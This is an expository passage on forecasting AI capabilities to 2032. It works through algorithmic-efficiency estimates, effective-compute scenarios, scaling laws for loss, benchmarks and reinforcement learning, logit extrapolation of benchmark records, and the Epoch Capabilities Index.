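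g_A = g_Y / ε − g_C

Here g_A, g_Y and g_C are the yearly growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, the time horizon and training compute, measured in natural logarithms. ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε from two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes trained with the same methods. They got 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

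Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months (g_Y = 1.19) and compute grows fourfold a year (g_C = 1.39). The formula gives 1.19 / 0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, or 3.4-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues got about 3.5-fold from their own data, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Their estimate is close to an earlier one by Anson Ho and colleagues, but the interval is too wide to support firm conclusions.

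The answer also depends heavily on the trend in time horizons. With METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days, the same formula gives about 18-fold a year. Some of the increase may be real progress, but ε came from older models and an older version of the test, so it isn't well matched to the newer doubling time.

Estimates also differ in what they include and which level of performance they hold fixed. Ho and colleagues' figure excludes post-training, where developers have recently made large gains through reinforcement learning, while time horizons include it. Epoch AI found that the cost of using a model that reaches a given milestone has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. These declines are partly due to cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so they do not measure algorithmic progress directly, but their range shows that a single rate can be misleading.

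A more basic difficulty is that some improvements bring large gains only at large scale. If a new method halved the compute needed for a run of 10²² FLOP, and its advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in size, it would cut the compute needed at 10²⁶ FLOP by a factor of 32. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, followed a somewhat similar pattern. Its advantage over older designs grew as models got larger, so an experiment on small models would have missed most of the gain.

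So part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using more compute. If compute stopped growing, methods like these would stop getting more valuable, even if researchers kept inventing new ones at the same rate.

### Effective compute in 2032

A forecaster can project effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Both projections start in September 2026, with training compute at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the gain, measured relative to that date, at 1.

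In the slow case, investors become cautious. The budget for the largest training run grows 1.5-fold a year, chip performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold and runs stay the same length, so training compute grows 1.95-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, which is the low end of the range that Bengio and colleagues give.

In the fast case, compute grows fourfold a year until September 2030, when it reaches 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the run uses about 9% of the world's AI chips. That is slightly more compute than Epoch AI considered feasible by then in its 2024 study. Afterwards, that share of chips stops rising and compute grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with the stock of chips. Algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year throughout.

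| September 2032 | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Growth in training compute since 2026 | 55-fold | 1,700-fold |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 64-fold | 1,800-fold |
| Growth in effective compute | 3,500-fold | 3.2 million-fold |

The two cases end up about 900-fold apart, with compute and algorithms contributing almost equally to the gap. The figures for September 2033 would be 3.9 times higher in the slow case and 9.1 times higher in the fast one, and those for September 2031 would be lower by the same factors. A freeze in spending would produce less than the slow case, and AI that sped up its own development could produce more than the fast one.

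### If compute growth slows

The table pairs slow compute with slow algorithms, but it isn't obvious that they go together. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they do. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the only input to those experiments is compute. Ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run this gives:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

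Here g_E is the growth rate of compute for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth would halve the time horizon's growth rate.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, to estimate how a slowdown might delay AI progress. In their projection, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, it reaches a one-month horizon seven years later than the trend implies.

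A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 is reached in 2030, but one due in 2032 is reached in 2036. The delays are also longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, for which Whitfill and colleagues found weak evidence. Allowing for diminishing returns raised their estimated delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Their baseline uses the older seven-month doubling time, so their dates are probably too late, but the same reasoning applies to a faster trend.

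The evidence for the model is limited. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the relationship between compute and time horizon was nearly linear on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. But most of those horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. More importantly, the test held the algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether better algorithms depend on more compute. The historical record can't show this either, because compute, staff and investment all grew quickly over the same years, and any of them could have driven the progress.

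Researchers matter too, and Whitfill and colleagues tried adding them to the model, with staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year as they have at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then slowed growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This result supports the main model only if the supply of researchers keeps growing at the pace of human hiring. If AI can do much of the research, labour could grow far faster than it ever has, and algorithms might improve quickly even with little new compute. The main model rules this out by assumption. *AI in 2030* also treats algorithmic progress as closely tied to compute, but Epoch AI calls this a key uncertainty.

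If compute grows fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon grows about 1,250-fold in six years. Slowing compute growth to twofold a year would reduce that figure by an amount that depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. If it relies entirely on compute, the doubling time becomes 14 months and the horizon grows about 35-fold in six years. If it doesn't rely on compute at all, the doubling time is about 9.5 months and the horizon grows about 190-fold.

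A forecaster who thinks algorithms can advance without much more compute should add a case to the table that combines slow compute growth with fast algorithmic progress. Effective compute would then grow about 100,000-fold by September 2032, roughly 29 times as much as in the slow case.

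## Turning projected inputs into capability with scaling laws

In the slow and fast cases, effective compute in September 2032 is 3,500 times and 3.2 million times its 2026 level, but forecasters can't infer a model's abilities directly from either figure. They usually use a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to a series of smaller training runs to predict the result of a larger one. The best-tested laws forecast how well a model will predict text. Using that to forecast scores on useful tasks takes a second, much less reliable step.

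### Predicting the loss

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they fitted this formula to the results:

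L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

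The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for this model (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data roughly halves the last two terms and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. Training compute is about 6ND, so this improvement takes a hundred times the compute, or 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10²³.

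The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse.

| Constants | E | A | B | α | β | Loss at 70 billion parameters | Loss with ten times the parameters and data |
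|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2,085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

A forecaster can't infer much about ability from either row alone. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.81 to about 6.1. That reduction could be enough for a model to start writing working programs, or it could hardly matter. The loss averages over every token, including the easy ones, so the few that decide whether a proof is correct barely affect it.

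Loss laws extrapolate well under good conditions. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to small training runs on particle physics data and then predicted the loss of five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The worst error was 0.66%. Even an error that small can matter, because in the corrected Chinchilla example it equals about a seventh of the loss reduction from a hundredfold increase in compute. The Chinchilla formula has done less well with language models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grew.

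The constants also depend on the training text. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the best model size is 40 billion parameters on one dataset and 73 billion on another, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Poor tuning can make a scaling law impossible to find. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate. They couldn't find a usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 256, they found one that accurately predicted the loss of larger models.

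Such details have misled the field before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained several large models on too little text. Two years later, Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

### From loss to a test score

A test score can't rise above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it rarely falls far below guessing. Researchers therefore often link loss to score with an S-shaped curve. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which is about cleaning training data, uses the common two-step recipe of predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The curve can be written as:

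score = b + (1 − b) / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

Here *b* is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and *k* is the steepness of the curve.

On a test with four options per question, *b* is 25%. If L₀ is 1.90 and *k* is 20, a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 raises the score from 48% to 89%. If *k* is 5, the same fall raises it from 59% to 71%. On a harder test with an L₀ of 1.70 and a *k* of 20, it raises the score only from 26% to 32%. Errors in the predicted loss also carry over to the predicted score. With the first set of values, if the loss turned out to be 1.89 instead of 1.81, the score would be 66% instead of 89%.

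Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, avoid this by skipping the loss. They predict accuracy Q directly from training compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

The constants A and α differ by benchmark, and for multiple-choice tests the researchers first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. When they fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger, the average error over 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the formula can predict the performance of the next model in a series, but if compute grows fourfold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes only about 16 months.

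Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested longer extrapolations in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tried to predict how well the model trained with the most compute would do at school mathematics from models trained with less. The predictions became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The longest successful extrapolation is probably OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, which, according to Krajewski and colleagues, used models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

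Many tasks are less predictable than those favourable cases. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or fell as models improved. Sometimes the trend depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean scaling law in one study but rose and fell in another.

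The researchers classified the shapes of curves and didn't make predictions and score them, so the 39% isn't a success rate for forecasts. They counted a sudden rise followed by a plateau as irregular, even though an S-shaped curve might fit it. Still, someone who picks a task today can't assume that its score will follow a simple law.

Loss predicts ability most reliably when the training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite work showing that models trained on the same data to equal loss have equal abilities, even if their size or design differs. A forecast for 2032 can't rely on that, because developers will probably train on much more model-generated data.

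### Scaling laws from other people's models

Outsiders rarely know a frontier model's loss, but they can fit an *observational scaling law* to the published scores of existing models:

1. Put the scores in a table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Combine the columns into a single general score. The usual choice is the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. In a 2024 study by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, it captured about 80%.
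3. Fit a line that predicts the general score from compute or release date.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a particular benchmark from the general score.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried this on 38 models and six benchmarks. They repeatedly fitted the curves to older models and predicted newer ones. They also tried replacing the general score with a chess-style Elo rating, based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Typical errors for the best models, in percentage points, were:

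| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the general score | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |

The test included few frontier models, so small differences in the table mean little. But the two best routes both started from the release date. One likely reason is that the date also reflects better algorithms, which this measure of compute leaves out. The measure also excludes compute used for reinforcement learning and inference.

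The date alone predicted capability better than an estimate of compute did, which is awkward for anyone forecasting from inputs. But unlike a forecast based only on the date, a law based on compute can represent a slowdown like the one in the slow case.

Models trained with similar compute also differ widely in capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the score that a given amount of pretraining compute makes attainable after further training, rather than the average model's score. The attainable score is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it still depends on the software around the model. In tests by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools solved about 33% of a set of real programming problems, while the best public system using the same model solved 62%.

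### Sudden jumps in ability

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, with a series of models scoring near zero or chance before a slightly larger one does well. Researchers call these *emergent abilities*, and they are a serious problem for extrapolation because the smaller models' scores show no trend to extend.

The scoring rule explains some sudden jumps in test scores. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of the problems. At 95% per step it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady improvement at each step therefore produces a jump in the score. Giving partial credit, or measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, would show the improvement earlier.

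The jump still matters. If a program works only when every part is correct, its user cares about the all-or-nothing score. A sensible approach is to forecast the smoother measure and convert it to the all-or-nothing score, while checking whether errors are independent.

Other jumps remain when researchers change the scoring metric, and Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work that found some of these "stubbornly emergent". Krajewski and colleagues credit Zhengxiao Du and colleagues with another explanation, that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold. The good results that Krajewski and colleagues report are weak evidence about such cases, because the team fitted its curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing.

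*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites tasks on which performance gets worse with scale, and others on which it gets worse before improving.

Repeated attempts can give some warning. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 20 tries will all fail 98% of the time, while 5,000 will produce about five successes on average. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the number of attempts also changes the scaling law. Their fitted curve for school mathematics levelled off below a perfect score with one attempt per problem, but not with about a hundred or more. In practice, extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right answer.

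### Reinforcement learning has a different curve

Pretraining laws can't predict what reinforcement learning will add. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law that could. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

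R is the share of problems that the model solves after C units of reinforcement-learning compute. R₀ is the starting share, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B is the steepness.

In their longest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its path up to 100,000. With a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000, or 2.8 times as far. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so these results mainly show that performance on familiar kinds of mathematics is predictable over a short range.

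The ceiling can also change. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and larger models and longer answers raised it too. An apparent plateau may therefore be the limit of one training recipe, and six years is long enough to find another.

Some developers use a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over a short range, this straight line is hard to tell apart from the S-shaped curve. Suppose a model's score starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and has now reached 40%, with a steepness of 1. At that point, both rise at a rate of about 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. After a further hundredfold increase, the S-shaped curve gives just under 60% and the straight line gives 86%.

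*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two laws on real training runs. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both laws were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

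Training on one skill can also weaken another. In one study, mathematics training usually raised a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem on the first try but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for one try and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 tries. No single estimate of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore applies to every ability.

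### Why a one-off shift can look like a trend

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from reinforcement learning and from inference compute, using OpenAI's published graphs for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

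Developers could afford such increases because they started from almost nothing. Suppose reinforcement learning initially uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, and pretraining stays constant:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total from the latest tenfold step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09-fold |
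| 100% | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5-fold |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to the total cost of training, but the third multiplies that total by 5.5. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 and came out four months later. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

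Growth of tenfold every four months is a thousandfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points to a score, as Ord's estimate implies, reinforcement learning contributes 45 points a year during the catch-up and 9 points a year afterwards. Extending the catch-up trend to 2032 would therefore overestimate the later annual contribution fivefold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached equal spending on the two stages in July 2025, so the trend in reasoning models since 2024 probably includes much of this one-off gain.

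Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's estimate rests on too little data, a few points on graphs with some of the numbers missing. Newer training methods may also get more from the same compute. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a better recipe more than doubled the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope in Ord's example would reduce the necessary increase in compute from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. This is a strong objection to Ord's exact number, but spending is still limited, so once reinforcement learning is a large part of the budget, further gains have to come from a bigger budget or better methods.

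Inference has a similar limit. A model that writes 30 times as many tokens per task costs about 30 times as much to use, and customers won't accept that increase every year. However, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Each token cost more in December, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Forecasters can use this decline to estimate how much reasoning a fixed budget will buy, but if they also multiply by a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, they will count some improvements twice.

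### How far 2032 lies beyond the data

The Chinchilla experiments used models of up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, so no run can have used much more than 5 × 10²² FLOP. The largest training run in September 2032 is projected to use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the slow case and 1.6 × 10³⁰ in the fast one, which are 6 and 7.5 orders of magnitude beyond the range of the Chinchilla data.

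At that distance the formula is no longer informative. With the corrected constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts a loss of 1.84 in the slow case and 1.83 in the fast one, a gap smaller than the standard error of 0.03 in E alone. The fast case would also need about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, more than twice the highest estimate of the public text that people have written.

A fairer test starts from the best models of 2026. The largest run then grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude in the slow case and 3.2 in the fast one. With better algorithms included, effective compute grows by 3.5 and 6.5. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, assume about one order of magnitude a year, or six by 2032. The tests of scaling laws cover much shorter distances:

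| What researchers predicted | Longest extrapolation | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4's success on programming problems | 1,000-fold | 3.0 |
| Loss of particle-physics models | 113-fold | 2.1 |
| Pythia's success at school mathematics | About 100-fold before predictions became unreliable | 2.0 |
| Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | 6.7-fold | 0.8 |
| Success after more reinforcement learning | 2.8-fold | 0.4 |

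Even the slow case exceeds the longest of these once it includes better algorithms. It's also unclear whether algorithmic progress moves a model along the same curve, as the idea of effective compute implies, or changes the curve. Genewein and colleagues think that if effective compute grows exponentially, capability could grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially.

If two orders of magnitude is a reasonable limit, a law fitted in September 2026 would be usable until about mid-2028 in the fast case and early 2030 in the slow one. A forecaster can use it to predict model performance over that period, then refit it with the new results. For 2032, scaling laws are more useful for showing how a slowdown in compute would change a forecast than for predicting the score.

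## Extending benchmark scores and capability indexes

A forecaster can also leave the causes of progress aside and extend the test scores themselves. A straight line through percentages soon passes 100%, so the usual method stretches the scale near both ends:

1. Keep only the record-setters, meaning models that scored higher than every model released before them. An average of all releases would mix the best systems with small, cheap ones.
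2. Write each score as a fraction *p* and convert it to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.
3. Fit a straight line to the logits by release date and extend it.
4. Convert the result back to a score with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

Suppose the record on a hard programming test was 10% in January 2025, 20% in July 2025, 35% in January 2026 and 50% in July 2026. A model that scored 30% in April 2026 is left out because it set no record. The logits of the four records are −2.20, −1.39, −0.62 and 0. The best-fitting line through them rises by 1.47 a year and reaches 2.20, the logit of 90%, in December 2027.

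This assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If some questions have wrong reference answers, the ceiling is lower. With a ceiling of *c*, the logit becomes ln(p / (c − p)), and the dates move:

| Assumed ceiling | Record reaches 80% | Record reaches 90% |
|---:|---|---|
| 100% | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| 92% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 85% | End of 2027 | Never |

All three curves pass within two percentage points of every past score, so the scores can't show which ceiling is right. Finding the right ceiling requires checking the benchmark questions.

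Flawed questions can hold the highest achievable benchmark score well below 100%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If a fatal error always costs a model the point, the highest achievable score was about 67%. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors of any kind at 42%. Checking every question is slow, but Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a quicker method, which looks for questions with an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers across models. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it ranked as most suspicious were flawed.

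Even with the right ceiling, a single benchmark can't support a forecast for the early 2030s. The line in the example predicts a score of 99.97% for January 2032, by which point the test would no longer measure progress. At the same rate, a test on which the best model scores 2% today would reach 90% in about four years, before the forecast period begins. In practice, Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

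### A forecast for early 2026 and what happened

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used a version of this method to predict scores about a year ahead. Of the six methods they had backtested, they chose the one that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. Using a general score instead of Elo had been slightly more accurate, but nearly every frontier model had a public Elo rating.

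The forecast takes two steps:

z = a + b × t

logit(y) = f + g × z

Here *t* is the release date, *z* is the Elo rating and *y* is the benchmark score. Substituting the first line into the second gives a straight line from date to logit, as in the simple method, but using two steps allows each to draw on more data. The researchers fitted the first line to the record-setters in Elo, and the second to every model with a score on the benchmark.

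Their backtest also shows why step 1 of the procedure matters. Release date was the worst of four predictors of scores across all models, with a typical error of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the general score. For record-setters alone, release date was the best starting point. Companies release strong and weak models in the same month, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its score, but record scores rise fairly steadily over time.

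The main forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems, and models in a simple agent with little tuning would solve 54%. The highest score a major developer had reported by then was 80.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The same model solved about 74% in a simple agent.

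The forecast was 6 points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for simple ones. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their predictions too cautious, but this happened only for the simple agents. In their data, elaborate software had added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. The gain was only about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.5, probably because developers now train models to work as agents.

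They also predicted that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% that April. This was close to the forecast, but OpenAI had already stopped using the test, partly because, as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* recounts, many of its tasks could reject a correct solution. OpenAI also found signs that frontier models had memorised some of the answers. A very high score on a test with broken tasks could mean that few are broken, or that models remember the expected fix.

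On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasts were 66% for the best agents and 55% for simple ones. The highest score in one public collection from early 2026 was 55%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The collection probably had no result for the newer Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the top scores listed, so 55% may understate what the best agents could do.

These results support extending a trend by about a year but are weak evidence about longer periods. Some of the backtest's evaluation windows covered only two months. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering, the predicted date for matching the expert baseline was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

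### Putting many tests on one scale

A longer forecast needs a measure that carries on when individual tests saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by assuming that a single number can describe a model's capability. The formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped inverse of the logit. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

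Because the formula links benchmarks, it can be used to estimate a model's score on a test it never took. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second, so the second is one unit harder. Model B takes only the second and scores 73%. B is therefore one unit more capable than A and two units above the difficulty of the first test, on which it should score 88%.

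Real scores don't fit together that neatly, so software adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They gave the software no dates or compute figures, so the method doesn't force capability to rise smoothly over time.

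The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The version that Epoch AI now maintains, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

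Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two that have the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. The steeper slope makes ARC-AGI better at separating similar models, but WeirdML stays informative for longer as models improve.

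Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend for three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They described the gain as three times the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

They also converted the projection into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their published formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4. That is 11 weeks of round-the-clock time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, so anyone who quotes the projection needs to state how many hours they count as a week.

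Scores from June 2026 allow a rough early check of the projection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the old scale and are 20 points apart on the new one, so one old unit equals about 24 new points. With that conversion, the line projects a score of about 161 for June 2026. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, released that month, a score of 162. The match is good for a simple line, but it covers less than a quarter of the time between late 2025 and the middle of the forecast period.

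### The new model and the faster trend

Until November 2026, Epoch AI calculated a single best estimate of each AI model's capability and judged the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data. It then switched to a Bayesian method by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, dated 4 November in Epoch AI's *Publications*. The new method starts from a wide range of possible model capabilities and benchmark difficulties, then gives more weight to the combinations that better explain the scores. Epoch AI reports the weighted average as the model's capability.

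The new model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier benchmarks less influence on the result. The assumed noise is largest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards either end of the scale. If a benchmark's standard deviation is 10 points in the middle, it is about 4 points at an expected score of 95%. The method can also give the probability that one AI model is more capable than another, which is hard to read from two overlapping intervals.

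The scale's fixed points can magnify measurement error in a long forecast. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because the scale defines them as 130 and 150, but the gap between the models could still be mismeasured. A model at 250 would be five times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so any error in measuring the gap between those two would grow fivefold.

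Several overlapping analyses provide evidence that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year at the same date, but warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The September 2026 update, which separates reasoning models from the rest, gives the rates of 6 and 14 points a year mentioned earlier.

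A detected break may be a false alarm. When Ho and colleagues tested their detector on artificial data, it usually caught a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

The cause is less clear than the speed-up. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, but *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in time horizons seems to begin around February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's own scores suggest that progress among non-reasoning models sped up too. The best of them gained less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then almost 9 in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130, so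 the early pace could be wrong, but reasoning models may be only part of the explanation. If so, a forecaster who credits them with the whole acceleration would expect too large a slowdown when gains from reasoning models run out.

The shape of the trend is also unclear. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, mainly by how well each predicted scores up to six months ahead, and several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well as the best one. Suppose one forecaster expects scores to rise by a steady 14 points a year and another expects that pace to increase by 2 points each year. Their predictions would differ by a quarter of a point after six months, far less than the error in measuring any model, but by 36 points after six years.

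By November 2026, the highest score on the index was 174. This was at the top of the range expected from the trend Epoch AI fitted in September, which projected a November record of about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The change of method came between the projection and this score, and may explain part of the difference.

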